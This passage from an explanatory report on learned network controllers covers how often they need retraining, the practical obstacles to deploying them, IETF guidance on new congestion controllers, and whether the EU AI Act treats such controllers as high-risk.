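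It is less clear how often a learned controller needs retraining. The Puffer team retrained Fugu's predictor every day, which took about six hours on a server with 48 processor cores. But when it compared the current predictor with older versions, some many months old, it found no benefit from daily retraining. This suggests that a controller can need little upkeep when conditions are fairly stable. Facebook's team nevertheless planned to retrain weekly or daily. It had also limited its trial to the website, where it could update code faster than in phone apps, although it expected larger gains on mobile networks. Such practical constraints are consistent with Brown's survey, in which operators named integration as an obstacle more often than trust.

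These cases do not show how much each obstacle matters. They date from 2019 to 2022, and the organisations that built the controllers published most of them. A company that rejected a learned controller because nobody understood it would have little reason to publish the result. Still, the evidence does not suggest that opacity alone held these controllers back. Opacity affected the form in which Facebook tested its policy, but small gains and slow hardware would have held back even a fully readable controller.

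### Standards and law

The formal requirements for these controllers focus more on their effects than on their readability. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, revised its guidance on new congestion controllers in RFC 9743 (2025), *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*. The guidance covers whether a proposed controller avoids severe congestion, long queues and heavy packet loss, whether connections that use it share capacity fairly with one another, and whether they harm connections that use existing controllers.

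The last question matters to an operator who wants to replace BBR with Sage gradually, because the two would share her links during the transition. ReGuard's tests ran each controller alone on a separate emulated link, so they don't cover this question. The IETF's guidance applies to proposals it is asked to publish, so an operator doesn't need its approval to run Sage in her own data centre, but she can still use the criteria as a test plan.

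The European Union's AI Act could subject providers of learned controllers to requirements on risk management, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, among others. As adopted in 2024, it classifies AI systems as high-risk, and so subject to these requirements, if they are intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. This infrastructure includes public communications networks, cloud services and data centres, so many operators of learned controllers work in the relevant sector.

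But most of their controllers are probably not safety components. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, describe safety components as systems that directly protect physical infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. A program that chooses video bit rates doesn't directly protect any of these, and a congestion controller is part of a network's normal operation.

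A controller that divides mobile capacity between ordinary users and emergency services is a harder case. The Act's definition of a safety component also covers components whose failure endangers health or safety, and a failed emergency call could do that. An operator should get legal advice before deploying a learned controller for this purpose, even if the same software would be outside the high-risk category on an ordinary office network.
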